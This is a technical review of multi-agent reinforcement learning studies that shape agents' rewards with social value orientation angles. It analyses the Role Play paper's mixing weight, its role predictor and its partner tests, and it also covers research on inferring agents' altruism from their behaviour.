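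The rescaling makes the size of these gaps hard to interpret. The random agent did worst in every scenario, and when it does very badly, all the trained agents get similar scores near the top. Agapiou and colleagues saw this in Coins, where every trained agent appeared to do well although none had learned to cooperate.

In Externality Mushrooms, varying the partners' skill helped much more than varying their motives. Adding earlier versions of the partners raised the score by 0.145 when the partners had mixed social value orientations and by 0.234 when they were all selfish. Replacing selfish partners with mixed ones raised the score by 0.007 without the earlier versions and lowered it by 0.082 with them.

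### Stag Hunt and Chicken

In Stag Hunt, the selfish agents learned to defect, so a learner that trained with them had no reason to try for the stag. The mixed group contained both cooperators and defectors. A learner that met them did best by finding out which it was facing, and it learned to cooperate mostly with cooperators. This gave it an advantage with cooperative strangers. It also cooperated occasionally with defectors, which earns 0 points instead of 2 and may have reduced its lead. (Madhushani and colleagues write that both choices earn the same against a defector, which doesn't match their payoffs.)

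The learner also came to adapt to its partner in Chicken, where it tended to swerve for partners that went straight and go straight against partners that swerved. That is the right response to a partner that never changes, and the learner did better than the other learners against test partners that always swerved. But it scored lower overall than the learner trained with selfish agents. That learner swerved some of the time regardless of its partner.

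Madhushani and colleagues trace the deficit to test partners that cooperated about 40% of the time. Learners trained with selfish agents cooperated with these partners at a rate closer to the partners' own and earned more. A lack of practice with retaliation may also have contributed, because the frozen training partners never retaliated the way one test partner does. That partner swerves until the learner goes straight once, and then goes straight for the rest of the episode. Over 50 interactions with it, an agent that always swerves gets 150 points, while one that goes straight once and swerves from then on gets 5 + 49 × 2 = 103.

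### Why mixed angles failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The mixed group had learned only unconditional strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so each member either always cooperated or always defected, whatever its partner did. A selfish learner earns more by defecting against either kind, so it gains nothing by finding out which kind of partner it has. The learner therefore always defected, as it would have after training with selfish agents.

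Many of the test partners respond to how an agent treats them. The table shows what three strategies would earn over 50 interactions if every choice were pure.

| Test partner | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| Always defects | 50 | 0 | 49 |
| Cooperates until the first defection | 54 | 150 | 150 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 54 | 150 | 150 |

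Always defecting is the best strategy in four of the ten scenarios, where the partner's choices don't depend on the agent's. In the other six, the partner reciprocates in some way. Two of these partners start by defecting and switch to tit-for-tat only if the agent defects back, so the agent has to punish them first and then cooperate.

All the learners defected against every partner, but those trained with selfish agents scored 0.777 and 0.783, while those trained with mixed angles scored 0.738 and 0.702. Madhushani and colleagues leave this difference for future work to explain. Their measure of defection may obscure a real difference in behavior, since it counts an agent as defecting whenever it holds more red resources than green. An agent with three red and one green counts the same as an agent with seven red and one green, although the first earns 4.5 points from a pure cooperator and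 the second earns 4.75. The learners may also have differed in how quickly they gathered resources and how many interactions they fitted into an episode.

The comparison does not include the agents with SVO angles. Some of them might have done well, because always cooperating earns 150 points from several of the reciprocating partners. Agapiou and colleagues trained agents that shared all their reward. These agents did worse than selfish agents on average across Melting Pot, but better in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games.

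The agents had memory and played repeatedly, so the game allowed them to learn to reciprocate, but their rewards gave them little reason to. An agent at 75° places the same high value on its co-player's points however the co-player has behaved, so punishing a defector lowers the agent's own shaped reward. A selfish agent would have reason to cooperate with a partner that might retaliate, but partners with high angles keep cooperating even when it defects. Adding agents with other angles would not solve this. For example, an agent at −45° would also defect unconditionally in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

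### Partners that give a reason to reciprocate

Other studies disagree about whether varied partners help. *PopGen* (2026) found that in games where all players share one goal, larger and more diverse populations raised its learner's reward with its worst new partners. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that a more behaviourally diverse population led to worse coordination with new partners. Coordination improved when the population encouraged the learner to infer what its partner was doing. The Prisoner's Dilemma result fits this, because the mixed group varied a great deal but gave the learner no use for such inferences.

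Designers can also vary agents' rewards in more ways than a single angle allows. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives training partners many kinds of hidden reward functions and proves that, for any fixed policy, some hidden reward can produce it. *Role Play* instead trains one model that can act according to any orientation.

Social preferences can lead to reciprocity if agents are unsure of them. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) drew new preferences for every episode instead of fixing them for each agent. In a two-player game, these preferences amount to SVO angles between 0° and 90°. Each agent saw only a noisy version of how much it and its co-player valued each other's reward. An agent that doesn't know whether its co-player values its reward has good reason to watch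 and respond to what the co-player does.

Baker then removed the preferences and the noise and had the agents play an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents trained selfishly always defected. Agents trained with uncertain preferences mostly cooperated with one another and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity never appeared when agents on the same team shared reward equally and everyone knew the teams.

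Selfish agents can also learn to cooperate if some of their partners react to them. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained selfish agents in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes with another learning agent and half with simple programs defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. An unconditional partner, like those in Madhushani and colleagues' group, would have the same probability in all five cases.

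These agents learned to work out a partner's strategy within an episode and adapt to it. That made them open to extortion, in which a partner rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile but keeps the larger share. When two agents tried to extort each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and they ended up cooperating. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only with other learners, or if they were told at the start of each episode who their partner was.

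An agent trained only with the simple programs also learned to adapt, but a new agent trained against it learned to extort it. Madhushani and colleagues' learner likewise trained only with frozen partners, so more varied partners might have taught it to adapt to its partner but still left it open to exploitation.

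## Eight roles and a mixing weight

Most of the agents described so far kept one angle throughout their training. In *Role Play*, Long and colleagues instead train a single policy to act out any of the eight orientations on the ring. Their reward for Harvest and Cleanup adds a term to the weighted-sum form:

shaped reward = w × own reward + (1 − w) × (cos z × own reward + sin z × average reward of the others)

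Here z is the role's angle and w is the mixing weight, which is between 0 and 1. Long and colleagues set w to 0.3. Because their games have two players, the average is the co-player's reward.

At w = 0 the first term disappears and the agent learns from the plain weighted sum. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) uses this version, with no mixing weight, in simulated traffic. At w = 1 only the agent's own reward is left, so all eight roles become the same selfish agent. In between, the agent optimises a compromise between its role and self-interest, and this compromise has its own angle.

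### The effective angle

Own reward appears twice in the formula. Collecting the terms gives

shaped reward = (w + (1 − w) cos z) × own reward + (1 − w) sin z × average reward of the others

The two coefficients mark a point in the plane of the ring, and the direction of that point is the effective angle, the one the agent in fact optimises:

tan(effective angle) = (1 − w) sin z / (w + (1 − w) cos z)

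The signs of the coefficients determine which quarter of the ring the angle is in. For the prosocial role at w = 0.3, the coefficient on own reward is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.707 = 0.795 and the coefficient on the co-player's reward is 0.7 × 0.707 = 0.495. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.62, so the effective angle is 31.9° instead of 45°.

The point's distance from the origin also changes. In the plain weighted sum it is always 1, but with a mixing weight it is

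length = √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w) cos z)

The table gives the results for all eight roles at w = 0.3.

| Role | Role's angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on others' reward | Effective angle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualistic | 0° | 1.000 | 0 | 0° | 1.00 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.795 | 0.495 | 31.9° | 0.94 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0.300 | 0.700 | 66.8° | 0.76 |
| Martyr | 135° | −0.195 | 0.495 | 111.5° | 0.53 |
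| Masochistic | −180° | −0.400 | 0 | −180° | 0.40 |
| Sadomasochistic | −135° | −0.195 | −0.495 | −111.5° | 0.53 |
| Sadistic | −90° | 0.300 | −0.700 | −66.8° | 0.76 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.795 | −0.495 | −31.9° | 0.94 |

The mixing weight shrinks the ring to a radius of 0.7 and shifts it 0.3 to the right, so the roles are no longer evenly spaced in angle around the origin. The individualist and prosocial roles are 31.9° apart, while the martyr and masochist roles are 68.5° apart.

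At 90°, the altruist would give up any amount of its own reward to gain the co-player a single point, but at 66.8° it gives up at most 2.33 points for that point. Its combined reward is 0.3 times its own reward plus 0.7 times the co-player's, the same as for an agent that keeps 30% of its reward in Willis and colleagues' reward exchange.

The sadist is indifferent to its own reward on the plain ring, but now it values that reward. It will give up as many as 2.33 points to reduce the co-player's reward by one, so it behaves like an extreme competitor. The competitor will give up at most 0.62 points for the same reduction, compared with one point on the plain ring.

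At w = 0.5, the effective angle is half the role's angle, so it is 45° for the altruist and 22.5° for the prosocial role. The masochist is an exception because its two terms cancel and its combined reward is always zero. When w is above 0.5, the masochist has an incentive to raise its own reward, just like the individualist.

### What the roles do in simple games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperation is dominant at SVO angles above 33.7°. The prosocial role at w = 0.3 falls just short of this threshold. If the co-player cooperates, the agent gets a shaped reward of 3.87 from cooperating and 3.97 from defecting. If the co-player defects, it gets 2.47 from cooperating and 1.29 from defecting. Its best choice is therefore still the opposite of the co-player's. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium between two such agents, each cooperates 92% of the time.

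To find the mixing weight at which this starts, set the ratio of the two coefficients above 2/3:

0.707(1 − w) / (w + 0.707(1 − w)) > 2/3, so 0.707(1 − w) > 2w and w < 0.26

The next table does the same for other roles, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt payoffs given earlier.

| Role | Behaviour or preference | Holds while w is below |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.26 |
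| Altruistic | Always swerves in Chicken | 0.33 |
| Altruistic | Puts more weight on the co-player than on itself | 0.50 |
| Altruistic | Always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.60 |
| Competitive | Always hunts alone in Stag Hunt | 0.41 |
| Competitive | Always goes straight in Chicken | 0.51 |
| Martyr | Counts its own gains as a loss | 0.41 |
| Masochistic | Counts its own gains as a loss | 0.50 |

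At w = 0.3, only the first row fails. When w is above 0.5, even the altruistic role gives more weight to the agent's own reward than to its co-player's, so a designer who wanted altruists would end up training moderately prosocial agents.

Long and colleagues did not train their agents on these matrix games, and missing a threshold in them does not necessarily matter in Harvest or Cleanup. An agent in the prosocial role values a co-player's apple at 0.62 of its own. In Willis and colleagues' experiments, a value of 0.5 or less was enough for cooperation in both games, although those experiments used seven players and different training. In *Role Play*, the collective return was also higher with the prosocial role than with the individualistic role, for all three kinds of test partner in both games.

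The shift matters when comparing studies, because an agent labeled 45° in *Role Play* has the same preferences as a 31.9° agent in the Coins studies, which used the plain weighted sum. The word "prosocial" also has two meanings within *Role Play*. One test partner, called a "prosocial agent", learned from the sum of both players' rewards, which is 45° under the plain weighted sum, while the prosocial role puts less weight on its co-player's reward.

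A designer can undo the shift by choosing a larger role angle. At w = 0.3, a role at 47.4° would reach the Prisoner's Dilemma threshold, and one at 62.6° would weight both players equally. As long as w is below 0.5, the designer can produce any effective angle by choosing the right role angle. The mixing weight therefore changes only which angle goes with each role name and how large the rewards are.

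### Reasons to keep some own reward

Long and colleagues call w a hyperparameter that adjusts the impact of the role-based rewards, which they add as intrinsic motivation for learning role-specific strategies. They also acknowledge that the choice of reward function strongly influences learning. Neither point justifies keeping any of an agent's own reward, so the reasons below are inferences from the formula and from other systems.

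One plausible reason is that an agent's own reward is easier to learn from. At w = 0, an altruist gets nothing for eating an apple, and its reward depends entirely on a co-player that behaves almost at random early in training. At w = 0.3, it gets a reward of 0.3 as soon as it eats an apple, so it can learn what apples are and how to reach them.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) supports this. It describes OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Each agent's reward blends its own reward with the team's average, and a number called team spirit sets the weight on the average. OpenAI's researchers ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1, at which every agent gets the team's average. On the ring this is 76.0°, the angle that maximises total reward in a group of five. But they found that a lower team spirit early in training made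 the learning signal less noisy, because each agent got clearer feedback on its own fighting skills.

This argument supports a mixing weight that falls to zero as the agents improve. A fixed weight of 0.3 leaves the altruist at 66.8° even after it has learned all it can from the extra signal. The argument is also weaker for *Role Play* than for a system with a separate network for each agent, since the shared policy can learn how to find and eat apples from the individualistic role.

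Letting altruists keep some of their own reward can also prevent a deadlock between them. Suppose two altruists stand next to an apple that will disappear if neither eats it. At w = 0, each altruist gets 1 if the other eats the apple and 0 otherwise, so it never has a reason to eat. At w = 0.3, it gets 0.7 if the other eats, 0.3 if it eats and 0 if the apple disappears, so it still prefers to leave the apple to the other but would rather eat it than waste it. The populations of pure altruists that McKee and colleagues trained had a related problem, since a few agents had to eat against their own preference.

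A third possible reason is to restrain the self-destructive roles, but this is less convincing at this value of w. The masochist's penalty for eating an apple falls from 1 to 0.4, but it still does best by eating none. The martyr and the sadomasochist still lose 0.195 per point they gain, down from 0.707. A mixing weight large enough to stop the masochist from avoiding reward would remove the role. The traffic study avoids the problem more simply by limiting its angles to between −90° and 90°, where the weight on own reward is never negative.

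### The cost of weaker roles

Mohamed and colleagues tested a reward with the same structure. Each agent receives its own full reward plus α times the role's weighted sum, so the weight on its own reward is 1 + α cos z and the weight on others' is α sin z. Apart from overall scale, this is the *Role Play* formula with α = (1 − w) / w, so w = 0.3 corresponds to α = 2.33. Because of the extra 1, the agent's own reward still counts at 90°, where cos z is zero.

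In one version, they applied these weights when updating the policy, without changing the reward. They compared this with a simpler preference that adds a multiple of the others' outcomes to the agent's own unweighted outcome. In Escape Room, one of their test games, three of five agents must each give up 1 point to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 points each, which makes the best possible total 17.

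In Escape Room, the agents with an angle used 60° and α = 5, which gives weights of 3.5 and 4.33 and an effective angle of 51.1°. They earned 4.7 on average. The agents with the simpler preference used weights of 1 and 3, or 71.6°, and earned 15.7. In Harvest, the agents with an angle earned 213, almost the same as the 211 earned by plain selfish agents, while those with the simpler preference earned 416. In Cleanup, the two designs earned similar returns, 1,205 with an angle and 1,286 with the simpler preference.

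Mohamed and colleagues attribute the difference to the limit the angle sets on the weight given to others. However large α becomes, that weight can't exceed tan z (1.73 at 60°) times the weight on self. The Escape Room result varied widely between training runs, and the two designs also differed in a training setting, so the weights may not account for the whole gap.

The payoffs alone don't explain it either. If two agents are already at the lever, a third that joins them loses 1 point and raises the others' average by 5, so an angle above 11.3° makes pulling worthwhile, and 51.1° is well above that. The difficulty probably comes earlier, when nobody else is pulling and an agent loses a point on each attempt without helping anyone. A role can therefore be strong enough to sustain cooperation but too weak for agents to learn to cooperate in the first place.

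### Unequal reward scales

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change what the agent learns. In *Role Play*, one network learns all eight roles, and the mixing weight gives them rewards of different sizes. The lengths in the first table range from 1 for the individualist to 0.4 for the masochist. Without a mixing weight, every length would be 1.

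Large rewards tend to produce large adjustments to a network, so the roles with short lengths may have less influence on the shared policy. OpenAI Five had a similar imbalance because characters grow much stronger during a game and collect far more reward late in it. Without a correction, training neglected the early stages, so the researchers reduced most rewards by 40% for every ten minutes of play. It is unknown whether the shorter roles in *Role Play* were neglected in this way, and the gap between 1 and 0.4 is modest.

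A control experiment by Mohamed and colleagues suggests that the scale of the reward can affect even a selfish agent's behaviour. They set the angle to 0°, so the social term contained only the agent's own reward. In Harvest, the collective return rose from 211 to 302, and the average apple was eaten at step 108 instead of step 46, which suggests that the agents depleted the apples more slowly. Mohamed and colleagues describe this control as only rescaling the agent's own reward, but their social terms generally use smoothed rewards, so the control may also have changed when the agents received the reward. Either way, a change in behaviour after adding a role term does not prove that the agents value one another's rewards.

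Dividing each role's shaped reward by its length would remove the differences in scale. The result is the weighted-sum form at the effective angle, so a designer could get the same preferences by dropping the mixing weight and training the altruist at 66.8°.

### Reversed angles and weights

*Role Play* prints the angle as arctan(own reward / others' reward), which inverts the usual definition. The reward angle and the slider measure both put the others' reward in the numerator. With the printed formula, an agent that takes every apple has an angle of 90° and would be classed as an altruist, while one that leaves every apple to its co-player has an angle of 0° and would be classed as an individualist. The slip is easy to miss because an equal split gives 45° under either definition.

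The reward formula in *Role Play* follows the usual definition, because it multiplies an agent's own reward by the cosine, so agents trained with it have the orientations their names suggest. The paper's printed definition would mislead only someone who used it to classify agents by the rewards they actually receive.

The letter w is a more likely source of error. In *Role Play*, a higher w makes an agent more selfish, even though "adjusting the impact of role-based rewards" could suggest the reverse. In the target-angle penalty, a higher w makes the agent care more about how the group divides its reward. Other studies use different letters and are no more consistent:

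| Weight | At 0, the agent learns from | A higher value gives more weight to |
|---|---|---|
| w in *Role Play* | The role's weighted sum | Own reward |
| w in McKee and colleagues | Own reward | The target split |
| α in Mohamed and colleagues | Own reward | The social term |
| α in Wei and colleagues | The others' return | Own return |
| Team spirit in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Own reward | The team's average |

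Values of w don't transfer between formulas either. McKee and colleagues used w = 0.2 in HarvestPatch, where w sets the size of a penalty in points per radian and can exceed 1. In *Role Play*, w = 0.2 would mean that 80% of the blend comes from the role. The prosocial role would then have an effective angle of 36.5°, enough to make cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma above.

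## Training one policy to play every role

Researchers usually prepare an agent for unfamiliar co-players by training a pool of varied partners, then training the agent to play with them. Madhushani and colleagues did this, as do the four rival methods tested in *Role Play*, each of which uses a pool of 16 policies. The agent can only learn to deal with the kinds of behavior in the pool. Long and colleagues replace the pool with a single policy that can act in any of the eight roles. During training, it plays against itself in randomly chosen roles, so each role also provides partners for the others.

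### The training loop

Every agent in the game runs the same neural network. The agents differ only in an extra input, the role, which consists of eight numbers: a 1 for the assigned role and a 0 for each of the others. Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each trial, the system draws a role at random for every agent. With two players and eight roles, there are 64 possible pairings.
2. At each time step, a second network, the role predictor, guesses the co-player's role from everything the agent has observed so far and from the agent's own role.
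3. The policy picks an action from the current observation, the agent's own role and the guess.
4. The game returns the extrinsic rewards, and the system converts them into the shaped reward for each agent's role.
5. After a batch of trials, the system adjusts the predictor to bring its guesses closer to the true roles, and adjusts the policy to raise the shaped return.

The predictor needs the agent's own role because co-players respond to it. A co-player that keeps its distance from a competitor may behave differently next to an altruist. Step 5 is possible because the system assigned the roles, so the correct answers are available for training. In a test with a stranger, there is no correct answer to learn from, and the predictor can only estimate which of the eight roles the stranger most resembles.

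The role input contains no information about angles. It represents the prosocial role as no closer to the altruistic role than to the sadistic one, and the network learns what each role means only from the rewards. A user can't set the trained policy to an orientation of 30° because no input represents that angle.

The method for updating the policy is RL², a form of meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks. Here, each task is a co-player with a particular role. The policy's memory lasts for a whole trial. The network's weights change only between trials (slow learning), while within a trial the agent adapts by remembering what its co-player has done (fast learning). *Role Play* lists a trial length of 10, which in RL² normally means ten episodes. An agent can then learn what its co-player is like in the early episodes and use that knowledge in the later ones.

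Guessing co-players' roles becomes much harder in larger groups. One co-player has eight possible roles, but the four co-players in a group of five have 8⁴ = 4,096 possible combinations of roles, and the six in a group of seven have 262,144. Long and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and all their experiments use two players.

### When the co-player fits no role

A stranger's policy will rarely match one of the eight roles exactly, so *Role Play* includes a theorem about strangers that come close. A stranger is ε-close to a role if, for every observation and every action, the stranger's probability of taking the action divided by the role's probability differs from 1 by less than ε. For an episode of T steps, the theorem states that

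|return with the stranger / return with the role − 1| ≤ εT

The return here is the learning agent's shaped return. If εT is small, an agent that plays well with the role should also play well with the stranger.

The proof relies on an approximation. The probability of a whole episode is a product with one factor for each step, so replacing the role with the stranger multiplies it by T ratios, each between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The proof replaces this product with the sum of the ratios' deviations from 1, which is at most εT. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), from which Long and colleagues take the definition, keeps the product and gets

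(1 − ε)ᵀ × return with the role < return with the stranger < (1 + ε)ᵀ × return with the role

A two-step game shows that the sum is too small. Suppose an agent gets a point only if its co-player takes a certain action twice in a row. The role takes that action with probability 0.5 and the stranger with probability 0.55, so the ratio is off by 10%. The agent's expected return is 0.25 with the role and 0.3025 with the stranger. This is a 21% increase, but the theorem allows barely more than 20%.

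This error is minor when εT is small. Over 1,000 steps with ε = 0.0001, the sum gives 10% and the product gives 10.5%. With ε = 0.001, they give 100% and 172%, which are both too large to guarantee much.

Negative returns cause more trouble. Both bounds are derived from the probabilities of episodes and apply to the average return only if no episode has a negative return. When gains and losses nearly cancel, a small change in the probabilities can change the average return by a large factor.

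Suppose a competitive agent with a mixing weight of 0.3 stands next to an apple that either player could take. It gets 0.795 if it eats the apple and −0.495 if the co-player does. If the co-player plays a role that leaves the apple 40% of the time, the agent's expected reward is 0.4 × 0.795 − 0.6 × 0.495 = 0.021. With a stranger that leaves the apple 42% of the time, the expected reward is 0.047, more than twice as much, even though the stranger's probabilities of leaving and taking the apple are each within about 5% of the role's. With a stranger that leaves it 38% of the time, the expected reward is negative.

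The sadistic role has the same problem, and so does every other role in a game where a co-player's beam can cost an agent points. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training* avoids it because its players score by delivering soup and never lose points. For *Role Play*, bounding the difference between the two returns would work better than bounding their ratio. By the same argument, the return for any of the eight roles can change by at most (1 + ε)ᵀ − 1 times the average absolute return with that role.

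Even a corrected theorem would apply to few real strangers, because the definition covers every action, including rare ones. If a role fires its beam 1% of the time and a stranger fires it 2% of the time, ε has to be more than 1. The theorem gives a reason to expect that small differences do little harm, but whether eight roles are enough to prepare an agent for strangers depends on the experiments.

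### Tests with three kinds of partner

Long and colleagues trained three partners for zero-shot evaluation in two-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup. The selfish partner learned from its own reward, the prosocial partner from the sum of both players' rewards, and the inequity-averse partner from a reward with a heavy penalty for being behind and a light one for being ahead. In Cleanup, the researchers replaced the selfish and inequity-averse partners' beam-firing action with standing still, because these partners otherwise became unresponsive during training.

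The four rival methods vary their pools in different ways. TrajeDi rewards policies for producing different sequences of play, and BRDiv looks for partners that score well with some agents and badly with others. AnyPlay adds an intrinsic reward meant to help agents trained by self-play cope with new partners. HSP gives its training partners their own hidden reward functions. The table shows the collective return with each partner and the spread after the ± sign.

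| Method | Harvest: selfish | Harvest: prosocial | Harvest: inequity-averse | Cleanup: selfish | Cleanup: prosocial | Cleanup: inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyPlay | 21 ± 5 | 25 ± 5 | 3 ± 9 | 12 ± 8 | 2 ± 12 | −2 ± 4 |
| TrajeDi | 20 ± 5 | 24 ± 6 | 3 ± 11 | −3 ± 21 | −23 ± 16 | −22 ± 13 |
| BRDiv | 12 ± 9 | 16 ± 6 | −27 ± 17 | 9 ± 10 | 2 ± 17 | −5 ± 9 |
| HSP | 22 ± 8 | 23 ± 14 | 5 ± 11 | 11 ± 9 | 8 ± 12 | −1 ± 4 |
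| *Role Play*, individualistic | 7 ± 13 | 13 ± 14 | 6 ± 6 | 13 ± 11 | 24 ± 13 | 9 ± 11 |
| *Role Play*, prosocial | 20 ± 4 | 24 ± 6 | 15 ± 4 | 23 ± 14 | 38 ± 8 | 23 ± 7 |
| *Role Play*, altruistic | 21 ± 4 | 26 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 23 ± 13 | 40 ± 7 | 19 ± 11 |

In Harvest, the prosocial and altruistic roles did about as well as the best rivals when the partner was selfish or prosocial. They had a clear advantage only with the inequity-averse partner, where no rival scored above 5. Long and colleagues attribute this to the agent having learned to avoid aggressive co-players and keep harvesting. In Cleanup, these two roles had a large advantage with every partner, and even the individualistic role beat all four rivals.

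The spreads are often as large as the gaps between methods. With the selfish partner in Cleanup, for instance, the prosocial role scored 23 ± 14 and AnyPlay scored 12 ± 8. The spreads probably describe variation between episodes. If so, they do not show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

The *Role Play* policy's advantage in this comparison may also come from the wider range of co-players it trained with, rather than from the roles in its input. It met selfish, competitive and sadistic co-players throughout its training. The rival methods come from research on purely cooperative games, so Long and colleagues trained them on the collective reward. This matches the score in the table, which should help them, but it also means that they hadn't trained with agents that had selfish goals before they met selfish strangers. A pool of 16 partners with different SVO angles would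 help to separate the two explanations. When Madhushani and colleagues tried a smaller pool of this kind, it gave their learner little advantage with strangers.

The individualistic role did badly with the selfish partner in Harvest, scoring 7 while the four rivals scored between 12 and 22. The agent tended to fire its beam at its partner, which removes the partner for a few steps and leaves more apples for the agent. This lowers the collective return, but an individualist's reward encourages it. Collective return can therefore show whether a role is good for the group, but not whether the agent has learned the role well. Researchers could measure learning with the agent's own return for the individualist, or with the shaped return for roles in general.

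The *Role Play* agent adapted to its partner in Cleanup, but its high scores depended on a very unequal division of work. With the selfish and inequity-averse partners, it cleaned the river all the time while its partner stayed in the orchard. With the prosocial partner, it cleaned while the partner harvested and harvested when the partner left the orchard.

Long and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each role there is a set of positive, negative or neutral preferences for events, such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a soup, rather than an SVO angle. Angles would be nearly useless in a game with a shared score. If both players receive r, the weighted-sum form gives (cos θ + sin θ) × r, so the individualist, the prosocial agent and the altruist would all aim to maximize r, and the competitor would always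 get 0.

In Overcooked, the *Role Play* policy did better than competing methods with most of the scripted partners, especially in the most complicated kitchen. This is evidence for training one policy on many roles, but not for or against using the ring as the set of roles.

### How the roles behaved

Long and colleagues paired each of the eight roles with every role, including itself, for 1,000 episodes per pairing. The individualist earned the most reward, a result they connect to research on individualism in people. A simpler explanation is that it is the only role that aims solely at its own reward.

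The competitor was good at monopolising apples and hitting others with its beam, but its co-players often retaliated, and it ended many episodes with a large loss. It did especially badly with other antisocial roles. The sadist still made a small profit in Cleanup by exploiting its co-players. This is consistent with its role, because at a mixing weight of 0.3 the sadist puts some value on its own apples.

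In Harvest, the altruist sacrificed its own reward to help its co-player, while the prosocial role produced good results for the pair. In Cleanup, both roles cleaned the river and earned less than the competitors and individualists who ate the apples. Both roles contributed more to the pair's total when their partner was a martyr. A martyr loses reward by eating and gains when its co-player eats, so its reward favors cleaning and leaving the apples. An altruist therefore competes less to be the helper with a martyr than with another altruist. The *Role Play* project page has videos of all eight roles playing with a selfish partner in both games.

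Long and colleagues then removed the role predictor and the meta-learning. The roles' average rewards fell substantially, in some cases below zero. This suggests that agents need to work out who they are playing with, but reward is a poor measure for half of the ring. A masochist is meant to lose points, so a lower reward for that role could mean better training.

The predictor was usually right, though somewhat less accurate in Cleanup than in Harvest. When it was wrong, it tended to choose a role that behaves similarly to the correct one. These mistakes matter little, because an agent will usually respond to similar co-players in the same way. Some mistakes are also unavoidable. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, agents at −15° and 0° both always defect, so no predictor could distinguish them by their choices in that game.

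### Telling altruism from an agent's own goals

Every co-player in the predictor's training gets points from apples, so if one of them leaves an apple uneaten, the likely reason is concern for someone else or for the patch. The predictor wouldn't have this advantage with people or most other systems, because they might not want apples.

Other methods of inferring a co-player's disposition make similar assumptions. Yang and colleagues calculate a driver's or pedestrian's SVO angle from speed and distance travelled, which assumes that both want to get across quickly. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), an agent estimates how friendly a co-player is by comparing the value to itself of the co-player's action with the average value of all the actions the co-player could have taken. The comparison needs no list of roles, but it measures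 how the action affected the observer, not why the co-player took it, so a co-player that leaves an apple behind looks friendly whatever its reason.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when an observer can recover both an agent's goals and its altruism from its behaviour. In their model, an agent's total reward is

own reward + λ × average own reward of the others

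The altruism level λ is the same exchange rate as tan θ, so λ values of −1, 0 and 1 correspond to angles of −45°, 0° and 45°. The "intrinsic reward" in the first term refers to the agent's own goals, not a reward that a designer has added.

An observer can't identify the agents' goals from one group alone, even if the observer knows every λ. Suppose an agent gets a bonus whenever it enters a room and a suitably discounted loss whenever it leaves. The two cancel out over time and don't change the agent's best policy, so the observer can't tell from its behaviour whether it receives them.

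Watching the agent in two groups with different co-players can solve this. Suppose a chef keeps passing onions to a colleague whose goal is to cook. The chef may care about the colleague, or its own goal may be to pass onions. If the chef stops when paired with someone who only wants to deliver soup, concern for the colleague is the better explanation, because a change of partner changes how the chef would help but not the chef's own goals.

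By the theorem, an observer who sees each agent in two groups can recover every λ exactly and every agent's own reward up to a constant, if the co-players in the two groups behave differently enough. This condition concerns how the co-players change the probabilities of moving between states. For each of the agent's actions, one matrix gives these probabilities in the first group and another gives them in the second. The matrices for all actions, combined into one, must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This is one less than the number of columns, and the missing dimension corresponds to the constant.

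Observers need only one extra agent to form enough groups. For example, three agents can play in three different pairs, with each agent in two of them.

The theorem requires the agents to know one another's goals and to have the same λ towards everyone. They must also be in a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent responds to how the others play by choosing better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness. Villin and Dimitrakakis relax the equilibrium condition in their main practical method, which estimates the agents' policies from recorded play and then looks for goals and altruism levels under which those policies would be nearly optimal. This gives a range of plausible answers. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) also infers people's values from their choices with a measure of uncertainty, whereas the *Role Play* predictor outputs only a single estimate.

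The researchers tested the method on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, using four agents and 200 recordings of 1,000 steps. The error in λ, scaled so that random guessing has an error of 1, was 0.024 when the recordings covered all four possible groups of three agents and 0.352 when they covered one. A second method, which assumes the equilibrium, had errors of 0.040 and 0.059 in the same two cases, so a single group can sometimes be enough in practice. Two earlier methods, which the researchers adapted to this model but limited to one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

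The error of 0.024 is a squared error relative to random guessing, so it makes the typical error look smaller than it is. The true levels of λ ranged from −5 to 5. If random guessing means picking a number from the same range, the typical error in λ is about 0.63. An error of that size is only 2° on the ring between 4 and 4.63, but it is 32° between 0 and 0.63, enough to mistake an individualist for someone fairly prosocial.

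In a second test, three chefs worked in pairs in a small Overcooked kitchen. One chef got a reward for delivering soup, one for cooking, and one for both. All three were slightly antisocial, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' goals, then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose λ they set between −8 and 8. They compared the remaining chef's results with those the chef would get with a partner that knew the true goals. The error was 0.025 when the method had data from all three pairs and 0.330 when it had data from only one.

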